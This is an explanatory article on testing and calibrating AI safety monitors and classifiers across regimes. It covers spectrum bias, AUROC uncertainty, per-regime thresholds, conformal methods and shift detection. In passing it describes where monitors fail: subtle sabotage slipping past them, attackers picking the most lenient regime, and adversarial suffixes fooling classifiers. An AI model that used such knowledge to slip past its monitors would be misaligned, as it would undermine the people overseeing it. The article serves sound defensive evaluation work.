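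With a stricter threshold that also had to keep errors on disputed videos below 10%, the software confirmed only 2 of the 39. This threshold had to apply to every video because the votes of three experts wouldn't be available during an operation. That reduced the share of sufficient videos the software confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

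## How to test a monitor regime by regime, and how such tests mislead

Xiang and colleagues needed three expert ratings of each video to show that the surgical software made more errors on disputed videos. Medical researchers have compared how tests perform across different kinds of patient since the 1970s, and their methods also apply to safety monitors. But splitting the cases into groups can introduce errors, such as making a monitor's validity appear to reverse when it doesn't.

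### The spectrum effect in medicine

A medical test's recall and false positive rate depend on which patients take it. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a clinical study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

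Early blood tests for bowel cancer had this problem. *Comparison of CA 19-9 and carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) levels in the serum* (Kuusela, Jalanko and colleagues, 1984) found raised levels of the tumour marker CA 19-9 in 46% of patients with advanced cancer, but in only 1 of 26 (4%) with localized cancer. With so few patients, the true share for localized cancer could be as high as 20%, still less than half of 46%.

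Another marker, CEA, looked much better in known patients than in the general population. In *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in Whole Serum* (1972), MacSween, Warner and colleagues reported that their test detected 85% of cancers localized to the colon. In *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population* (1975), Stevens, Mackay and Cullen tested blood from 956 elderly people and followed their health records for four years. Of the 24 people who developed or died of cancers associated with CEA, only six had tested positive. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers several kinds of cancer and some of the tumours may not have existed when the blood was taken.

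Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a simulation. Each person has a true value of some quantity, such as fasting blood glucose, and has the disease if the value is 7.0 or higher. The test measures this value with some error, so it most often misclassifies people close to the cutoff. If the average value in the population falls, the disease becomes rarer and a larger share of the remaining sick people are close to the cutoff, so recall falls. Healthy people are now further from the cutoff, so the false positive rate falls too.

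A test's recall and FPR depend on how the true values are distributed, as well as on the share of people who are sick. With 20% of people sick, recall was 85% and the FPR 5% when the true values followed a single bell curve. When sick and healthy people formed two well-separated groups, recall was 98% and the FPR 1%. Researchers can create the second situation by recruiting sick people from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than in practice. A monitor's developers do something similar when they take unsafe cases from a collection of blatant attacks and safe ones from everyday chat.

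Usher-Smith and colleagues also illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected hospital patients with orthopaedic patients and reports a recall of 97% and an FPR of 3%. Another study, in the general population, reports 72% and 8%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. Both calculations account for how common the infection is among the doctor's patients, so the difference comes entirely from the patients in the two studies.

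### Testing a monitor in each regime

A tester should name the regimes and set a rule for assigning cases to each one before looking at any results. Otherwise the tester can too easily find a division that produces a reversal, as Huang showed with map zones. Searching for reversals after seeing the results can also make one finding look like several. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, searched real datasets and found that 20.3 to 47.8% of the reversals were redundant, for example because two columns divided the records in the same way. In a monitor's logs, a reversal for Portuguese and another for Brazil may come from the same users.

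For each regime, the tester reports the number of safe and unsafe cases, the recall and FPR at the threshold in use, and the AUROC. All three measures are needed because the AUROC doesn't detect a shift in the scale of the scores, while recall and FPR at one threshold don't show whether a new threshold would help. The AUROC should compare safe and unsafe cases only within the same regime, since comparisons across regimes can raise the AUROC of a score that merely tells the regimes apart.

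Each figure also needs a confidence interval. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 safe cases, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it flags 1 of 100, the estimate is also 1%, but the interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. For AUROC, a tester can use a *bootstrap*, which draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the AUROC. After a thousand samples, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If each agent task supplies many cases, the bootstrap should draw whole tasks, because cases from the same task aren't independent.

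Claiming that a monitor works better in one regime than in another requires testing the difference between them. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend dividing the difference between the two AUROCs by its standard error. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.70 in law, with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.60 in medicine, with a standard error of 0.08. Only the AUROC in law is clearly above chance. But the difference is 0.10 and its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.08²), or 0.094. The ratio is about 1.1, so there is little evidence that the monitor works better in law.

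### Matching on length and checking the text alone

Even within one regime, unsafe cases may be longer than safe ones, so a monitor can do well just by measuring length. *Matching* removes this shortcut. The tester sorts cases into bins by word count, then drops cases until each bin has equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. If the matching worked, a score based only on length should have an AUROC near 0.5. The same method works for difficulty, which a tester can estimate from how often other models solve the problem.

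Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, used matching to test uncertainty signals in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers questions using documents from a search system. Four open models wrote both faithful answers and answers with one unsupported change, such as a wrong date, to questions from two datasets. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, so length doesn't explain its success.

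But matching removes only the difference it targets. These models had inserted the errors on request, and a date that contradicts the supplied document may surprise a model more than its natural mistakes do. On 875 of RAGTruth's human-labelled answers, perplexity's average AUROC was only 0.584. The size of the drop suggests that much of the matched result was an artefact of the inserted errors, although other models had written the RAGTruth answers, which could also weaken the signal. Ansari and Agrahari instead take the RAGTruth result as confirmation that the matched result was not an artefact.

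A baseline that uses only the text can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to control for. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt already contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A simple text baseline, which measured how much the answers' wording overlapped, had an AUROC of 0.98 on one of the four and 0.69 to 0.89 on the others. The baseline's AUROC explained 81% of the variation in the detectors' AUROCs on these four datasets, but 8% on the other two, where the models had answered freely.

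Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's on the same dataset. This flag is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the detector relies on wording, because two scores can have the same AUROC while ranking different cases correctly. A tester could find out whether it does by comparing only cases with similar baseline scores. Some detectors worked without the shortcut. On HaluBench, one of the two datasets with free answers, two probes trained on labelled examples had AUROCs of about 0.91.

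### What an activation probe adds to confidence

Matching discards cases, so it becomes wasteful when there are several things to control for. A *partial rank correlation* removes their influence by calculation instead. The tester replaces every value with its rank, then uses linear regression to predict the ranks of both the monitor's score and the outcome from the ranks of the control variables. The partial rank correlation is the correlation between what is left over in the two, after subtracting these predictions. With a single control variable, it equals

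(*r*<sub>so</sub> − *r*<sub>sc</sub> × *r*<sub>oc</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>sc</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>oc</sub>²)),

where each *r* is an ordinary rank correlation between two of the score (s), the outcome (o) and the control (c). Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.50 with a model's errors and 0.60 with its lack of confidence, and lack of confidence has a correlation of 0.70 with the errors. The partial correlation is then (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.57, or 0.14. Most of what the probe appeared to detect was available from confidence.

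Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how controls affect the accuracy of probes that predict a language model's *loss* on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The controls were the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its most likely token, and the overall size of its activations. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they reduced the correlation between the probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, with a range of 44 to 76%.

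These percentages compare correlations, so they aren't shares of variance. For GPT-2, the correlation fell by 44%, but its square, which measures variance explained, fell by 68%.

The remaining signal also depends on what else the tester controls for. When Carmichael added the entropy of the model's output probabilities, the GPT-2 figure fell to 0.211. In a separate test, he added the predictions of a small network trained on the model's final layer, and the figure fell to 0.140. A more flexible adjustment for confidence left 0.319, so a curved relationship with confidence doesn't explain the signal. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014. GPT-2's activations contained some information about errors that wasn't in these output signals, but much less than one would infer from the raw correlation.

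The adjusted signal varied widely between models:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Partial rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |

Pythia is a family of models that share their training data and most of their training method. Among its eight sizes, the signal nearly disappeared in the two with 24 layers and 16 heads, and a rerun of the larger one, Pythia 1.4B, on slightly different data gave a signal of 0.100. During Pythia 1.4B's training, the signal fell from 0.314 after 1,000 steps to 0.106 at the end, while the model became better at predicting text. A developer who validated a probe on an early version could therefore find that it adds little on the finished model.

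The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but very different signals. Carmichael accepts that the training method also matters. Within Pythia, no other size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count.

Carmichael also reports a p-value of 0.036 for the gap between the two weak Pythia sizes and the other six. There are 28 ways to choose two sizes out of eight, and this pair gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/28. But the two lowest of any eight values would give the same result, so the p-value is meaningful only if the pair was chosen before the results were known. The shared design of the two weak sizes is better evidence.

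His study also shows how a narrow interval can mislead. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, probes trained on too few tokens gave almost the same result each time, close to the level of untrained probes. With more training data, the partial correlation rose to 0.215, so the small variation between the earlier runs showed only that the procedure was repeatable. Carmichael checked that the weak Pythia and Llama models stayed weak with ample data.

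The practical benefit is less certain. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence-based monitor missed. Flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about one in five, so this figure alone is weak evidence for adding the probe as a second alarm.

### Small regimes and many comparisons

Splitting the test set leaves fewer cases in each regime, so chance has a larger effect. For a monitor that can't tell *m* unsafe cases from *n* safe ones, the standard error of the AUROC is

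√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)),

assuming independent cases and no tied scores. The table shows the range that contains 95% of the AUROCs such a monitor would get.

| Unsafe cases | Safe cases | Standard error | 95% range at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.24–0.76 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.32–0.68 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.32–0.68 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.46–0.54 |

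With 20 safe and 20 unsafe cases, an AUROC of 0.35 is only 1.6 standard errors below 0.5, so it doesn't establish a reversal. A useless monitor would score at least that far from 0.5 about one time in ten. Precision depends largely on the number of cases of the rarer kind, so an estimate from 10 unsafe cases and 1,000 safe ones is only about as precise as one from 20 of each.

The risk of a false finding grows with the number of regimes tested. If a monitor is at chance in 20 independent regimes, testing each one at the 5% level will produce one false finding on average, with a 40% chance of at least one false reversal. With 20 cases of each kind per regime, the lowest of the 20 AUROCs will average about 0.33. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an AUROC would have to be below 0.22 to count as a reversal.

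Ansari and Agrahari report two reversals. When the search system supplied only one document, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on one dataset and 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on the other. Each result comes from 100 answers, of which 29 were supported for Gemma and only seven for Qwen. Gemma's AUROC is 3.4 standard errors below chance. Qwen's is lower but only 2.6 standard errors below chance, because it had so few supported answers. After correcting for the eight combinations of model and dataset, a result must be about 2.7 standard errors from chance to be significant. The evidence for a reversal is therefore good for Gemma and borderline for Qwen.

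Ansari and Agrahari suggest that the models filled gaps in the document from memory and so gave confident answers that the document didn't support. With two documents, both AUROCs rose to about 0.75. But the number of unsupported answers also fell, from 93 to 43 for Qwen and from 71 to 30 for Gemma, so the two conditions differ in the kinds of answers as well as the number of documents.

Small samples can hide a signal too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all 22 detectors had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and concluded that none did better than chance. They used 500 answers and held back 100 for testing. If the AUROCs come from those 100 answers, split about 31 to 69 between the two classes, the standard error is 0.063. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.62 could easily score 0.57. In Ansari and Agrahari's larger sample from the same dataset, the average token probability had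 an AUROC of 0.613 to 0.646.

### When a narrow regime lowers the AUROC

A monitor's AUROC is usually lower within a regime that leaves out the easy cases, a problem known as *range restriction*. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* gives an example with gold deposits and geological faults, in which the AUROC fell from 0.89 over the whole map to 0.79 within 20 kilometres of a fault, 0.71 within 10 and 0.66 within 5.

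Every deposit was within 17.9 kilometres of a fault, but some parts of the map were more than 120 kilometres away. Leaving out everything beyond 20 kilometres removed no deposits, only places that were trivially easy to rank below them. The AUROCs imply that these places covered about 48% of the map, since 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.79 = 0.89. Removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79, although the relationship between gold and faults had not changed.

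If a regime only leaves out part of the range of scores (range restriction), the share of unsafe cases at any given score should be the same inside and outside it. If requests with a score of 0.7 are unsafe half the time overall but only a tenth of the time in one regime, range restriction alone doesn't explain the difference. Either way, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.66 is a weak guide inside the regime, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the signal has changed, a probe trained on the regime's own cases may recover it, whereas if the regime merely contains harder cases, the monitor may need new information.

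### When the choice of cases creates a reversal

Selecting cases by something that depends on both the score and the outcome can create an association that doesn't exist among all cases. This is *Berkson's paradox*, which Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder. So the two conditions can appear to exclude each other among patients even if they are unrelated in the population.

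A company can make this mistake if it tests a monitor only on cases that its staff have already investigated. Suppose the monitor handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 are unsafe. Staff investigate every alarm, as well as every unsafe case that users report because it caused harm. If users report all the unsafe cases that the monitor missed, the investigated cases look like this:

| | All cases | Investigated cases |
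|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, alarm | 120 | 120 |
| Unsafe, no alarm | 80 | 80 |
| Safe, alarm | 490 | 490 |
| Safe, no alarm | 9,310 | 0 |
| **Recall** | 60% | 60% |
| **FPR** | 5% | 100% |
| **AUROC of the alarm** | 0.775 | 0.30 |

The monitor works, but it looks reversed among the investigated cases because safe cases are investigated only if they trigger an alarm. If the company also investigated a random 5% of the cases without an alarm and counted each of them 20 times, it could estimate the true rates.

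Begg and McNeil (1988) list incomplete verification among the biases that affect studies of radiological tests. The cancer study by Stevens and colleagues shows how it arises. Four years after the blood tests, doctors examined 21 people who had tested positive but seemed well, and found two hidden cancers. Counting these would raise recall from 6 of 24 to 8 of 26, but a fair estimate would require giving the same examination to people who had tested negative.

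Matching on such a variable can cause the same problem as selecting cases by it. An agent's transcript may be long because an alarm triggered extra checks or because the agent went wrong. A tester who compares only transcripts of the same final length could therefore create a false association between alarms and safe behaviour. Matching on the length of the original request is safer, since neither the alarm nor the outcome can affect it.

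### Choosing between pooled and separate results

Statistics alone can't determine whether to use the pooled or the separate results. In the table that illustrated Simpson's paradox, which compared two invented monitors, A had higher recall than B on both short and long cases, but B had higher recall overall. The separate results gave the fairer comparison because A's cases came mostly from the agent product.

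Now suppose the company assigns 2,000 unsafe agent tasks to the two monitors at random. Monitor B makes the agent justify each risky step, so most agents give up early and leave short transcripts that are easy to judge. The numbers in the table could be the same as before. But the short transcripts are now a result of using B, and comparing transcripts of equal length would ignore its main advantage. The fair comparison is the overall recall of 85% versus 54.5%. To tell the two situations apart, the company has to know why the transcripts are short or long.

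The choice also depends on what the operator will know when the monitor raises an alarm. Someone who can see that a request is in Portuguese can use the results for Portuguese. But a surgeon who doesn't have the experts' votes can't tell which videos are disputed, and so can't respond to them differently. The separate results are still worth reporting, because they show which patients the errors affect.

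Carmichael's raw and partial correlations apply to different practical questions but support the same answer to both. An operator who already monitors confidence needs the partial correlation, because it measures what a probe would add. If the probe will be the only monitor, the raw correlation is more relevant, since it doesn't matter whether the probe gets its information from confidence.

If the mix of cases stays the same, the pooled recall and FPR predict the monitor's overall performance well. If the mix changes, the operator can reweight the results for each regime. For example, monitor A catches 95% of short unsafe cases and 50% of long ones, so if 30% of unsafe cases will be long, it should catch 81.5% overall. The same calculation works for the FPR, using each regime's share of safe cases. It doesn't work for a pooled AUROC, which also depends on how the monitor ranks cases from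 different regimes against each other.

Reweighting assumes that the cases inside each regime stay the same. If the long transcripts contained blatant sabotage in the test but contain subtle sabotage in use, monitor A's recall on them may be far below 50%, which would make the forecast of 81.5% too high. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly warn that, for medical tests, adjusting for how common a disease is corrects only part of the difference between populations.

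## Setting thresholds for each regime and detecting when the regime has changed

Once an operator knows how a monitor performs in each regime, the easiest improvement is often to give each regime its own threshold. Suppose a monitor handles equal numbers of short and long requests. Scores for safe requests are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for short requests and 1 for long ones. Unsafe requests score 2 points higher on average in both regimes, and every distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

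| | One threshold at 2.34 | 1.645 for short, 2.645 for long |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, short | 1% | 5% |
| FPR, long | 9% | 5% |
| **FPR, overall** | 5% | 5% |
| Recall, short | 37% | 64% |
| Recall, long | 75% | 64% |
| **Recall, overall** | 56% | 64% |

The monitor ranks requests equally well in both regimes (AUROC 0.92), and only the scale of the scores differs. With a single threshold for both, nine in ten false alarms come from long requests, and the monitor misses almost two thirds of the unsafe short requests. Using a separate threshold for each regime catches more unsafe requests overall at the same false positive rate.

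### Reversed regimes and wrong labels

Changing the threshold cannot fix a monitor in a regime where its scores are reversed, as the invented role-play requests illustrated. If safe requests in a third regime had an average score of 2 and unsafe ones 0, a threshold with an FPR of 5% would catch about one unsafe request in 7,500. Flagging scores *below* 0.355 instead would bring recall back to 64% at the same FPR. If the cause of the reversal may not last, the regime needs a different signal.

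Separate thresholds also depend on recognising the regime. In the example, an unsafe short request mistaken for a long one has a 26% chance of raising an alarm instead of 64%. A safe long request mistaken for a short one has a 26% chance of causing a false alarm instead of 5%. If the system mislabels 10% of requests in each regime, the overall FPR rises to 5.8% and recall falls to 63%, which is still better than the 58% recall of a single threshold at the same FPR. The advantage disappears when the system mislabels the regime of about a quarter of requests.

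Deliberate mislabelling of the regime is a bigger risk than random error. If the label depends on something users control, such as the profession they claim to have, attackers can choose the regime with the most lenient threshold. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024), which studies how to correct for a changing mix of groups, leaves noisy and corrupted group labels to future work.

### Calibrating each regime separately

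*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use labelled cases to guarantee an error rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version for separate groups, called Mondrian conformal prediction. An operator who wants an FPR of at most 5% in every regime can apply it as follows:

1. Collect safe cases that played no part in training the monitor, and sort them by regime.
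2. In a regime with *n* safe cases, rank their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score whose rank is 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm for a new case in that regime if its score is above the threshold.

With 99 safe cases, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new safe case from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top five.

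The method needs at least 19 safe cases per regime, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of cases, *n*. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that when thresholds can take any value in a range, the same minimum applies to every fixed rule that uses only the regime's own cases and ignores their order. With fewer cases, such a rule can keep its guarantee for every possible distribution only by never raising an alarm.

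The conformal guarantee needs only 19 cases, compared with 59 for 95% confidence in a 5% limit, because it is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 19 cases the FPR averages 5%, but it exceeds 5% for 38% of the possible sets. The FPR varies less in regimes with more calibration cases. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) used the method on groups of 32 to 355 people. With a 10% error limit, the standard deviation of the true error rate would be about 5 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.6 for the largest.

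Regimes can also overlap, as when a request is both long and in Portuguese. Giving every combination its own threshold quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 combinations, which together need at least 19,456 safe cases. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate each overlapping group separately and combine the results so that every group keeps its guarantee. For a monitor, this means using the highest threshold among the regimes a request belongs to. The higher threshold can only make false alarms rarer in each regime, but it also makes correct alarms rarer. They also tried calibrating the combined rule directly, and neither approach was better in every case. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that a system can't observe, so a request might count as 70% likely to belong to one.

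### Why no method can guarantee every single case

Even with a guarantee for each regime, errors can be concentrated in one part of a regime. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee a 95% chance of being right for every individual only if its prediction intervals are infinitely wide on average.

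Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% accuracy in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of patients. One way to achieve this is to require 99.5% accuracy overall, because even if all the errors fall on one tenth of the patients, only 5% of that tenth are affected. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for prediction intervals. Using the same approach in a monitor would mean an overall FPR of 0.5% instead of 5%, which lowers recall on the short requests in the opening example from 64% to 28%.

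This limit applies only to a guarantee that covers all possible subgroups. A guarantee for each regime is much easier to obtain if the regimes are named in advance and their number is modest.

### Correcting the scores instead of the threshold

An operator can also correct the scores themselves. *Multicalibration* requires a score to be calibrated within every named group, even if the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it to protect against discrimination.

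Suppose a monitor estimates that each of 400 requests has a 30% chance of being unsafe. There are 100 requests of each kind in the table, and the operator wants the score to be calibrated for Portuguese requests and for long ones.

| Requests | Unsafe in fact | Initial score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| English, long | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
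| Portuguese, short | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Portuguese, long | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Overall, 30% of the requests are unsafe, so the monitor looks calibrated. At each step, the procedure finds a group of requests with the wrong score and replaces that score with the share that are actually unsafe. 40% of the Portuguese requests are unsafe, so their score rises to 40%. Half of the long requests that now score 40% are unsafe, so their score rises to 50%. Only the short Portuguese requests still score 40%, which is now too high, so the last step lowers their score to 30%. Correcting each group once would have missed this error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) similarly warns that separate recalibration fails when groups overlap. The short English requests keep their wrong score because neither named group includes them.

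Multicalibration gives a score the same meaning in every named group, but it doesn't equalise false positive rates (FPRs). With a 40% threshold, this monitor flags only the 100 long Portuguese requests, including the 50 safe ones. An operator who promised an FPR of 5% in each regime still needs separate thresholds.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) used this procedure to predict whether answers by the open model Qwen3 8B were right. Calibrating by topic left errors that cancelled out. Computer-security answers with 70 to 80% confidence had an average confidence of 76%, and 75% of them were right. But 50% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the others. Another language model can detect such features of the reasoning, so they can serve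 as regimes. Adding them to the topics reduced the mean squared error by 4.5 to 15.0% on four benchmarks.

Halving the permitted error for plain calibration takes about four times as many cases, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* implies that halving it for multicalibration takes about eight times as many.

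### Thresholds for monitors that check at every step

A monitor that checks an output repeatedly needs a limit on false alarms per output. Schirmer and colleagues therefore count a safe output as one false alarm if any of its steps raises an alarm, and set the threshold using whole outputs. This accounts for repeated checks regardless of how the steps depend on each other.

A threshold can carry one of two guarantees about the false positive rate (FPR). The first keeps the FPR within the limit on average over calibration sets, as the Mondrian method does. With 99 safe calibration outputs and a 5% limit, at most four of them may raise an alarm. The second keeps the FPR within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It requires an upper confidence limit for the FPR, rather than the estimate itself, to be within 5%. If that confidence limit is an exact binomial one, at most one of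 the 99 outputs may raise an alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with *e-valuators*, which model the distribution of scores at each step separately. On mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, the high-probability threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as one type of e-valuator, but earlier, after about half of the steps. A second type caught more at strict limits but exceeded its 5% and 10% limits with Mistral.

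The choice of signal mattered more than the rule. On Mistral's solutions, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of the wrong solutions when they used a model trained to judge each step, but only about half when they used token probabilities. A single threshold doesn't adjust for systematic changes in scores from one step to the next, and both guarantees require the calibration cases to resemble the cases the monitor will see.

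### Treating the classifier's verdict as the regime

Most regimes have to be defined by someone, and a monitor needs a way to recognise them. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use the safety classifier's own verdict as the label, since it is always available. Their method, RCV, treats "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts as separate regimes. A "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harm, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless.

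RCV adapts an existing classifier to a company's written policy without retraining the classifier. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, applies the policy to thousands of pairs of prompts and responses. For each possible verdict, the researchers then train a linear probe on the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that the verdict agrees with the policy. If this probability is below 50%, RCV reverses the verdict.

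One reason to treat "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts as separate regimes is that a shared calibration is less accurate for the rarer verdict. Suppose one shared probe gives many verdicts the same score, and that 90% of these are "safe" verdicts, of which 80% are right, and 10% are "unsafe" verdicts, of which 60% are right. A shared calibration would report a 78% chance of being right for all of them, which is 2 points too low for the "safe" verdicts and 18 points too high for the "unsafe" ones.

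In the experiments, the main benefit came from separating the probes rather than the calibration. Separate probes with a shared calibration raised agreement with the policy by 0.84 to 5.26 percentage points compared with a shared probe. Calibrating each probe separately as well changed the averages by less than 0.03 points. Missed harm and needless blocking apparently correspond to different patterns in the classifier's internal state, and one linear probe can't detect both.

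The researchers tested three classifiers on two datasets. In the table, "misses recovered" is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier passed and RCV then blocked.

| Dataset and classifier | Agreement, before → after | Misses recovered | FPR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
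| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

In three of the six combinations, RCV also raised more false alarms, so lowering the classifier's threshold could have recovered some of the same misses. Sandoval and Topcu ran a similar test, using a version of RCV that used only the classifier's final score. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, this version recovered 22% of the misses, compared with 70% for full RCV. The internal state therefore contains information that can't be obtained by changing the threshold on the score.

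RCV also copies the judge's mistakes. Agreement with human labels rose in four combinations and fell in two. The larger drop was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard was trained on some of these cases, which probably inflated the first figure.

### Using the same probes to detect change

RCV's probes can also signal a change in traffic without new labels. The system counts, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, how often the estimated probability of being right falls below 95% and below 50%. A *cumulative sum* test keeps a running total for each count. The total grows while such cases are more common than in normal traffic and otherwise shrinks towards zero, so a small but lasting increase eventually sets off an alarm. An increase in doubtful "safe" verdicts suggests missed harm, while an increase in doubtful "unsafe" verdicts suggests needless blocking.

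Sandoval and Topcu tested this with Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix. They left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then slowly mixed one of them into the traffic until it made up 30%. The test raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the traffic and about 420 cases from it had arrived. It also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs with unchanged traffic. A simpler test, which only compared the distribution of the classifier's scores with the normal one, detected all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, and had no false alarms.

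After an alarm, the operator labels 300 new cases, retrains the probes and checks them on another 300. The update passes if recall and FPR are at most 5 points worse than before the change. If it fails, the operator labels more cases, up to 1,500 in total. By this standard, RCV recovered in 79 of 100 runs, with a median of 600 labels.

The word "repaired" overstates the result for some of these runs. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79, and the median gain over all 79 was 1.4 points. The check is also imprecise, since recall measured on 300 cases has a standard error of 3 to 7 points. In one failed run, the researchers retrained the classifier as a last resort, but a larger test showed that the original classifier would have passed with an updated probe.

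Repeated changes are harder for RCV to detect. After each repair, it treats the new mix of traffic as normal. In two of five attack sequences, a later attack raised no alarm. In one of these, more than half of the "normal" traffic had by then come from earlier attacks. All the changes were simulated with single-turn English exchanges, and the tests of detection and repair used only one classifier. RCV also needs access to the classifier's internal state.

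### How quickly different classifiers reveal a shift

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared shift detection across four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. The detector used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set. For example, if 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 50% of the latest ones are, the gap is at least 0.4.

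The detector raised an alarm in every run. In 694 runs (86.8%), it did so only after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. The table shows the average number of new prompts before the alarm in these runs. It excludes long multi-turn prompts because the test cut most of them off before the harmful part.

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Singlish | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
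|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

Adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an algorithm optimises to fool a classifier, were the slowest shift to detect with DeBERTa and the fastest with Llama Guard 3. The delay measured with one classifier is therefore a poor guide to the delay with another. The size of this interaction between classifier and type of shift is uncertain. It explained 18.6% of the variation in delay among the 694 valid runs, but only 2 to 3% when Leong filled in values for the excluded runs.

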